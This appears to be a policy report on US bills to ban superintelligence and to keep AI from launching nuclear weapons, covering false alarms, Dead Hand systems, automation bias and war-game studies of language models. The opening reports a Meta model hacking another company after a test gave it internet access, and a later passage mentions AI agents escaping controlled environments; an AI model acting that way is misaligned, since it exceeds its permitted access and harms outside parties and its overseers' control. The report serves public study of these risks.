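Sanders mainly argued that the companies had admitted they might lose control of their products, so it was irresponsible to let them build more advanced ones. He feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. His office cited that summer's incidents, which involved Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

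Sanders's office also noted that the major AI companies had said they would halt or pause development if it became unsafe, and complained on 3 September that none had taken "meaningful steps" to act on this. That was somewhat unfair, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced pauses in August. But each company set its own terms, which supports Casar's objection to voluntary commitments. He argued that no other industry sets its safety standards by its own tolerance for risk.

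Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, the Associated Press reports. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. The endorsements show that some people with inside knowledge want a ban, but they are too few to show what most of their colleagues think.

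Sanders accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but he thought the possibility of catastrophe was reason enough to act. MIRI's researchers make a similar argument, that no government should accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

### The opponents' reasons

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and reduce families' costs (ITIF, 2026). Casar also expected AI to produce medical breakthroughs and did not think the bill would prevent them. He is probably right about many specialised scientific models, which developers can train with far less than 10^25 operations. But scientists also use large general-purpose models to write programs and analyse results, and the pause would delay better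 versions of these models.

President Trump objected for a different reason. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". He said the United States was beating China "by a lot" in an AI race whose winner would win everything. He also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams inferred from his remarks that he did not know superintelligence already had a specific meaning. If so, his promise to encourage it is weak evidence of his views on AI that surpasses human beings.

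The administration prefers voluntary measures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. The process lets officials learn about a model's dangers without delaying its development. But companies can decline to take part, and sharing a model just before release does not prevent accidents during training. The order is closer to outside evaluation, the first of Amodei's three steps, than to a pause.

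Competition with China is a stronger objection to this bill than it was to the 2023 letter. The letter proposed that every laboratory in the world pause for six months, whereas the bill would stop only American development, probably for longer. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would make up their average lag of seven months well before a department had spent a year hiring staff and writing rules. ChinaTalk's more optimistic estimate would allow a pause of about a year before Chinese developers caught up.

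The sponsors could answer that a lead is worthless if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. That is a good reason for both countries to stop, but a weaker one for the United States to stop alone, because a Chinese company could still build the system. The ban on superintelligence is easier to defend against this objection than the pause, because the ban would let American companies resume work on less powerful models once the department had approved them.

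Some people who shared Sanders's concern also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has discussed gradually raising limits on AI's abilities as safety techniques improve, an approach that a permanent ban would rule out.

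### After the November elections

The bill had little chance of passing. Republicans controlled both chambers, and members had struggled to agree even on much milder rules for AI. The bill remained in committee and will expire when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce it that month.

The bill's sponsors had wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in November. Democrats won both and will now choose the committee chairs, so the bill could get the hearing and markup that most bills never receive. They will have at least 250 seats in the House, where a majority is 218, so the bill could pass there without Republican votes even if 32 Democrats opposed it.

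The Senate is harder. Even if all 56 senators on the Democratic side supported the bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. They would then need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto:

| | Democratic seats | Votes to override a veto | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 56 | 67 | 11 |
| House | 250 | 290 | 40 |

Democrats are also unlikely to support the bill unanimously. Ahead of the elections, several of the party's possible presidential candidates published less drastic plans for AI, the Associated Press reports. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland proposed regulating AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Senators from states that depend on the technology industry may also be reluctant to vote for a pause that Trump is almost certain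 to veto.

Milder rules have more Republican support. In September, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. Congress could pass parts of the Sanders–Casar bill separately, such as the requirement to monitor frontier models, or add them to another bill that Trump would find hard to veto. The general pause would be the hardest part to pass this way because Trump has rejected it most clearly, and he will be president until January 2029.

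## The 2023 bill against launching nuclear weapons by AI

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Ken Buck of Colorado announced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act on 26 April 2023, four weeks after the Future of Life Institute's open letter became public. Lieu introduced the House version that day as H.R. 2894. Markey introduced the Senate version on 1 May as S. 1394, with Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley as co-sponsors. The bill was much narrower than the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed three years later, and it would not have stopped any company from developing AI.

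Twelve days before the announcement, Markey and Lieu had reintroduced a more ambitious nuclear bill. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023), that bill would have required the president to get authorisation from Congress before a first strike. The AI bill would still have let the president order a launch on his own judgement, which probably made it easier for Republicans to support. Buck was the only Republican among the four who announced it, but AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists five Republicans and 20 Democrats as co-sponsors in the House. The Senate version had no Republican co-sponsors.

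### What the bill contained

Several of the bill's nine opening findings make a legal and moral case for human control. The sponsors cite a treaty rule against using weapons in ways that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military advantage. They also cite the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which makes commanders responsible for reducing such harm, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgement to treat people humanely. The sponsors conclude that complying with international humanitarian law requires human control of nuclear weapons.

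This argument shows less than the sponsors wanted. The treaty rule comes from a protocol on mines and booby traps. More importantly, most of the harm to civilians would come from the nuclear weapon itself, whether a person or an AI launched it. A person can also order an unlawful strike, so human control cannot guarantee a lawful launch, though it may be necessary for one.

The bill follows its findings with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. The opinion is that nuclear weapons systems outside meaningful human control cannot properly comply with humanitarian law, and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

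Only the last part would have bound anyone. It forbids the government to obligate or spend federal money, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system outside meaningful human control for either of two purposes:

1. launching a nuclear weapon; or
2. selecting or engaging targets for such a launch.

To obligate money is to commit it, for example by signing a contract. An autonomous weapons system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Meaningful human control means human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. The bill does not define "control" itself, so it leaves open how much time or information a person needs to be in control.

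The prohibition does not mention AI, so it would have covered a program that followed fixed rules as well as a system that had learned from data. This is sensible, because a program that launches missiles whenever certain sensors go off could be very simple and still extremely dangerous.

The prohibition also covers only the "use" of such a system. The Pentagon could have researched, built and bought an automatic launch system without violating it. The section's heading refers to money to "deploy" nuclear weapons with such systems, but the clause below it does not use that word, so it is unclear whether the military could have left a finished system switched on and ready to respond to an attack.

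### The policies the sponsors cited

The sponsors drew on four sources of US policy. The closest to the bill's subject was the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of the administration's nuclear policy that a later administration can replace. In it, the administration promised that "in all cases" the United States would keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

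The definition of an autonomous weapons system comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This standard does not ban autonomous weapons, and what counts as appropriate can vary by weapon. The bill would have set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons by requiring human control of specific things.

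The findings in the Senate version cite the Pentagon's directive of November 2012, although the Pentagon had issued a new one on 25 January 2023, the date that *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026) gives for the current text. The outdated citation would have had no legal effect, because the prohibition uses the definition in force on the day the bill becomes law. The definition would then have been fixed, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban by rewriting its directive.

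Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an advisory body in the defence act for fiscal 2019. The commission recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" its existing policy that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. A statute would have affirmed the policy particularly clearly, but the bill did not require the president to negotiate with anyone.

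The most recent source was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the State Department issued on 16 February 2023. It called on all states to maintain "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons. It also asked them to design military AI so that people could switch off systems that behaved in unintended ways. The declaration did not bind any state, including the United States.

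### How a funding ban binds

Under the Constitution, the government can spend money only as Congress allows by law. Launching a missile requires paid crews, electricity and maintained equipment, so a ban on spending money to use a system amounts to a ban on using it. Congress often controls the military this way because a spending limit is harder for a president to dispute than a direct order about how to fight. A president could still claim that the ban interfered with his powers as commander-in-chief, and a court could hardly settle the question during a missile attack.

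The bill contains no penalties, but an existing law, the Antideficiency Act, makes it a crime for federal officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available. The threat of prosecution would do little to deter someone who expected a nuclear war within minutes. The ban would have more effect years earlier, when Pentagon lawyers review plans for a new system and contractors decide whether to build something the military could not legally use.

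The bill's ban would have applied to money for "any fiscal year", so Congress would not have had to renew it. In September 2023 Lieu offered a weaker version as an amendment to that year's defence spending bill. *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (House Rules Committee, 2023) would have forbidden the use of funds "made available by this Act" to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That ban would have expired with those funds unless Congress included it in the next spending bill.

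A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban by passing another law, or write an exception into a thousand-page defence act that few members would read in full. But either change would need a vote in both chambers, and opponents would have a chance to notice it. The Pentagon can change its own policies with much less debate.

The 2023 bill did not include a waiver that would let an official set the ban aside without returning to Congress. By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, which Representative Jill Tokuda proposed for the fiscal 2027 defence act, would require human approval before a member of the armed forces operates any weapon but would allow the Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement. A waiver is useful when legislators cannot foresee every situation in which a rule will apply, but the official most likely to waive the nuclear ban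 would belong to the administration it was supposed to restrain.

### Three cases

The ban would have applied to any system that could select and engage targets without further human intervention, unless a person still controlled the targets and the time, location and manner of use.

| Case | Can the system select and engage targets by itself? | Does a person control the launch? | Would the ban apply? |
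|---|---|---|---|
| A computer detects an attack, chooses targets and launches | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI chooses targets and a person approves or rejects the strike | No | Yes, at least formally | Probably not |
| An AI reports an incoming attack and people do the rest | No | Yes | No |

The sponsors had a fully automatic launch in mind, and the ban clearly covers one in which nobody has any part. Its coverage is less clear if the president switches on an automatic system during a crisis and tells it to retaliate if the United States is attacked. He could argue that he controlled the system by activating it, or a lawyer could argue that the "use" was the moment he did so. But the definition requires human control of the time of use, and a system that fires when its sensors detect an attack sets that time itself, so the ban would probably still have applied.

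Today's missiles also fly to their targets without human guidance after crews turn the launch keys. These missiles would not have violated the ban, because people choose the targets beforehand and the missiles only follow preset instructions.

The bill's ban does not apply to an AI that recommends targets and then waits for approval. The ban covers the use of an autonomous weapons system to select *or* engage targets, but a system counts as autonomous only if it can select *and* engage them. An AI that only recommends targets cannot engage them by itself. The word "select" would have mattered mainly for a system that could launch weapons but that the military used only to pick targets.

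The sponsors may have wanted a broader rule, since they defined meaningful human control to include control of target selection. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets, the AI has in effect selected them. But under the ban, how carefully the officer checked the list matters only if the system is autonomous. This exception covers a use that the military considers normal in conventional operations. In April 2023, AI advisers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Fox News that they wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options while people made the final tactical decisions.

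The bill's ban does not cover an AI that warns of attacks, because a warning system does not select or engage targets. If the AI wrongly reported an attack and the president ordered a launch because of it, its mistake would have started a war even though people controlled the targets, timing and weapons, as the bill requires.

Existing policy was broader than the bill. The Nuclear Posture Review required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. The sponsors quoted this passage in their findings, but their prohibition did not cover informing the decision, so the bill would not have written into law the part of the policy that applies to AI in early warning. That part is arguably more urgent, since the US military is much more likely to use AI to interpret sensor data than to let it launch missiles. How well people can check such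 a system depends partly on automation bias, their tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

### Whether the ban was redundant

The obvious objection to the bill is that Pentagon policy already required a human in the loop, as Engadget's *US lawmakers introduce bill to prevent AI-controlled nuclear launches* pointed out. No American official was publicly proposing to give an AI the power to launch, so the ban would not have changed anything the military was known to be doing. In *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, Thalen asked whether the effort was paranoia, a necessary safeguard or futile.

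The sponsors wanted to bind future officials. In a press release republished by Framingham Source, they described the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. They also hoped that a public commitment would encourage China and Russia to make one too, according to an article copied on the website techyes.

Later events support the claim that policy can change. In November 2023, nine months after issuing its political declaration, the State Department revised it and removed the sentence on nuclear weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. Neither decision suggests that the government wants AI to launch nuclear weapons. But two of the four policies that the sponsors cited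 proved easy to revise, and a statute would have been harder to change.

Congress also routinely writes nuclear policy into law. The House committee's defence bill for fiscal 2024, for instance, prohibited the Pentagon from reducing deployed land-based intercontinental missiles below 400, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A law against automatic launches would have been no more unusual, and it would barely restrict the military as long as nobody wants such a launch. The objection that the ban did too little is stronger than the objection that it was unnecessary, because legislators could have passed it and wrongly concluded that they had dealt with AI in nuclear decisions.

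### Whether a commitment weakens deterrence

Some people want to keep the option of an automatic launch. A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemies that it would strike back. An enemy might be more tempted to attack if it thought a sudden strike could kill the president or leave him too little time to respond. An automatic system would retaliate even in those cases. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this case in 2019 in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. They feared that faster weapons would leave a president too little time to decide, and suggested that the United States might need an AI system with responses chosen in advance.

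A milder version of the argument, which does not require such a system, is that an enemy may be more cautious if it is unsure whether American retaliation is automatic. Publicly ruling out automatic retaliation may therefore weaken deterrence.

The argument's weakness is that the United States already has another way to respond to a surprise attack. Its missile submarines are very hard to find, and enough of them would probably survive to retaliate hours or days later. If the president died, a successor could give the order. An automatic system would therefore add little deterrence unless an enemy believed it could destroy the whole chain of command and the means of sending orders to the submarines.

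An automatic system could also start a war by mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it had a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching because of a false alarm. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such launch would be:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

That is about 5 per cent. If an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one, the system would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than one in 1,000. If that chance was already lower than one in 1,000, extra deterrence could not make up for the accidents. Nobody knows the probabilities, but the military has had serious false alarms. In 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations first, and nobody launched.

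The milder argument is harder to dismiss, since uncertainty takes no resources and carries no direct risk of a false launch. But it conflicts with seeking similar promises from other countries. If the United States hints that it might automate its launches, Russia and China have a reason to do the same, and the safety of American cities would then depend on how reliable Russian and Chinese sensors and software are.

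### The attempts of 2023 and the bill's lapse

In the summer of 2023, the sponsors also tried to get the bill's main idea into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024. Lieu's first draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), dates from the end of June. It dropped the funding ban and instructed the Secretary of Defense to ensure that launching any nuclear weapon required meaningful human control, which it defined much as the bill did. Two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa, supported it along with four Democrats, according to Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* (2023).

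On 10 July Lieu filed a revised, one-sentence version. The House Rules Committee text kept the instruction to the Secretary but removed the definition. It was broader than the bill because it covered every nuclear launch, whether or not a system counted as autonomous. But it would have let the Secretary decide what meaningful human control meant, and it no longer mentioned the selection of targets.

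Members had proposed more than 1,300 amendments, and the House Rules Committee decided which ones could reach the floor. Its first list, *H.R. 2670*, has no entry for Lieu. According to the Congressional Record (2023), the House allowed 289 amendments under its first rule for the debate and 80 more under the next. Fox News (2023) reported that Markey filed more than a dozen amendments in the Senate, including one based on the bill. The defence act that became law that December contained neither Lieu's requirement nor Markey's ban.

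AIP lists introduction as the only action on either version of the bill, and BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023) records the Senate bill as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended. Neither chamber voted on the bill, although some websites state that Congress passed it. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, could also mislead a hasty reader, because its standard label describes the bill as "proposed and/or enacted" by Congress and now defunct.

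Buck left Congress in March 2024, so the other sponsors would have needed another Republican to lead a new attempt with them. Later bills that took up the idea have different titles and cover more than nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban the use of AI for targeting or launching nuclear weapons, for mass domestic surveillance, and for some other military uses, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Her ban names AI directly, and on its face it would also cover AI that chooses targets for a person to approve. In July 2026, Beyer, one of the 2023 sponsors, joined Representatives Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs in introducing a bill to require human judgement in lethal strikes by any autonomous or AI-enabled weapon.

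## What human control means when AI informs a nuclear decision

The 2023 bill's ban on automatic launches would not have covered AI used before a launch order to warn of attacks, analyze intelligence, plan strikes or advise the president. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That could mean anything from routine data analysis to warning of attacks.

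In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised in some form to keep people in control, but warn that AI may shape the assessments those people receive. Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn made the same point about conventional targeting at a congressional hearing on military AI in September 2026, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times).

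### One alarm, minute by minute

Suppose Russia launches a missile that will reach the United States in 30 minutes. In the table below, the times for satellite detection and radar confirmation follow Knight-Boyle's study, and the others are illustrative.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile's engines | Distinguish missiles from fires, reflections and space launches |
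| 1 to 5 | Warning teams report how confident they are, and officers start an emergency conference | Combine the sensor data with intelligence about Russian forces |
| About 10 | Ground radars identify the missile in flight | Predict its target |
| 10 to 15 | Officers brief the president | Summarise the evidence and suggest responses |
| 15 to 23 | The president decides | Estimate how Russia would react to each response |
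| 23 to 27 | The Pentagon sends the order, and crews launch land-based missiles | Check the message for errors |
| 30 | The missile arrives | |

The president has eight minutes in this example, and he sees almost none of the original data. If software misclassifies a reflection in the first minute, everyone after that relies on the error unless somebody compares the warning with evidence from another source. If the missile came from a submarine near the coast and arrived in half the time, officers would have to brief the president before they finished checking the warning, or he would have to accept that the attack might destroy some land-based missiles before he decided.

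### The false alarms of the Cold War

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar system detected the rising moon and reported it as missiles coming from Siberia. The alarm was at level 5, which meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack, according to *Man and Machine* (2013). Ellipses on the war room's map did not begin to shrink around the targets, as they would have in a real attack.

On 9 November 1979, a false alarm from a training program sent fighters into the air, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers found the mistake within minutes by checking the sensors directly. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused screens at several command posts to show incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles shown kept changing and differed between command posts, which made officers suspicious. The same fault caused another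 alarm three days later.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the best-known case, in which the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles on 26 September 1983, while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Serpukhov-15 bunker near Moscow. Petrov judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

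*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war that night, and that war would have been likely if Petrov had passed on the warning. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) claims only that a report from him could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate. The weaker claim seems safer, because several people above Petrov would still have had to act, and ground radars would soon have shown that nothing was coming.

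In each case, people caught the error by checking the alarm against something the faulty component had not produced, such as another sensor or their own idea of what a first strike would look like. An AI that merged every source into one confident assessment could hide the disagreements that made the officers in 1980 suspicious. However, these cases do not show how reliably people catch such errors, because a failure might have left nobody alive to record it.

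### Perimeter and the proposal for an American version

The Soviet Union also built a system for the opposite problem, an attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. The system was called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", and by Schwartz and Horowitz's account it worked as follows:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
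3. If they found it, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and gave the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

A person would therefore have made the last decision, but he would have known little beyond what the sensors had detected and that no one in Moscow was answering. An American copy of the system might have been legal under the 2023 bill, provided that person controlled the targets as well as the timing.

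Accounts differ on the human role in Perimeter. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles once it detected an attack, and does not mention an official in a bunker. It reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on "combat duty". A former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved, according to the same article. Russia reveals little about the present version, so outsiders cannot tell how much it still depends on a person.

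The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes the American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed that year as more automatic than Perimeter, one that "detects, decides, and directs" the strategic forces. Lowther and McGiffin feared that a faster attack, with hypersonic weapons or stealthy cruise missiles, could destroy the command system before the president had made a decision. In a passage that Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* reproduces, they called any reduction in the time to decide "inherently dangerous and destabilizing".

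Two months later, Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the article had attracted mostly critical attention. He explained that the provocative title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject. He and his co-author nevertheless repeated the proposal five years after the original, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. They cited China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's expansion, and argued that nobody knows whether the present system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision.

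Critics reply that such a system would have to learn from simulations, because nobody has data from real nuclear wars. They add that an enemy or a terrorist group might hack it. It could also act too fast for anyone to correct it, as automated trading did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Unlike that crash, a nuclear strike could not be reversed. Even Cox and Williams, who expect AI to help with many parts of nuclear deterrence, insist on a "human in the loop" for targeting and use.

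Lowther and McGiffin are right that shorter warning times are dangerous, but their remedy would remove the few minutes in which officers discovered the errors of 1979 and 1980. A president can choose responses in advance, but he cannot foresee every way the warning system might fail, such as a training program running on the wrong computer.

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. They found some evidence in all three groups, though inconsistent, that a nuclear threat was more believable or more effective if an automated system would carry it out. The public thought automation made an accident more likely, but the politicians did not. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they warn that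 other countries may find them tempting.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and reflected sunlight, and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attack. Suppose also that it detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks, and that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years it would produce, on average:

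False alarms: 1,000 years × 1,000 events × 0.001 = 1,000

True alarms: 1,000 years × 0.001 attacks × 0.999 ≈ 1

The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

The system is right 99.9 per cent of the time whether or not there is an attack, but about 99.9 per cent of its alarms are false. If better AI cut its error rate to one in a million events, there would be one false alarm in 1,000 years, and an alarm would still be only about 50 per cent likely to be real.

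A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose a radar confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. Its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 ÷ 1, or 99. The table shows the effect, again using the original system.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm in peacetime | 0.1 per cent |
| The same alarm, confirmed by an independent radar | 9 per cent |
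| The same alarm, confirmed by two independent sensors | 91 per cent |
| One unconfirmed alarm on a day when the chance of attack is 1 per cent | 78 per cent |

The last row represents a severe crisis, in which the alarm and the system are the same as in the first row but an attack was far more likely even before the alarm. Beliefs about the enemy's intentions can therefore matter more than the sensor's accuracy, and a computer's assessment of those intentions can also be wrong. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selective data that mostly confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces moved to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

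On this calculation, the person checking the alarms would see about 1,000 false ones for every real one. Someone who accepted only 1 per cent of the false alarms would still pass on ten of them for every real attack. Someone who rejected every alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every real attack. If AI made alarms much rarer, the checker would have fewer false ones to reject but also much less practice. An officer in Petrov's position might see only one alarm in a career, from a system that had never been wrong before.

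### Whether people question the machine

Automation bias would be especially dangerous in that situation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people made more of these errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both biases have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues. Simply telling officers to distrust AI would therefore not make them safer.

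Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

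The civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0 per cent of all trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, civilians followed it about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way.

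Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it. The number of trials behind the figure is close to the total for all AI advice in the easier rounds.

The results suggest that training may help, but the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. The participants were also students answering a survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. The experiment could not test whether people miss a danger when the machine doesn't flag it. Most importantly, the participants could look at the aircraft themselves. A president told that missiles are on the way has nothing comparable to look at, so his ability to disagree depends on whether his officers can give him independent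 evidence.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI that advises on strategy raises a different problem, because there is often no correct answer to check its advice against. Researchers have studied this kind of AI by having language models make the decisions in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations using five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, and the researchers ran three scenarios ten times per model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm did so in about 7 per cent. Escalation was often sudden, and the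 researchers found no reliable way to predict it.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed when the scenario changed. Nuclear weapons were not among the options.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The table shows how often each model reached or passed three levels of escalation.

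| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

Because the levels are cumulative, the first column may include games in which a model threatened a strategic strike without using a tactical weapon. The samples are small, and 7 per cent is a single game. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen actions more extreme. The simulation showed its opponent the result but not that it was accidental. No model ever made a concession, even when losing.

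GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because a nuclear warning also imposes a deadline. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time pressure.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, suggests that such high rates depend on the game. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country in the leading role and repeated each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

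The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to a crisis question agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. On average the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised one model's rate by eight percentage points.

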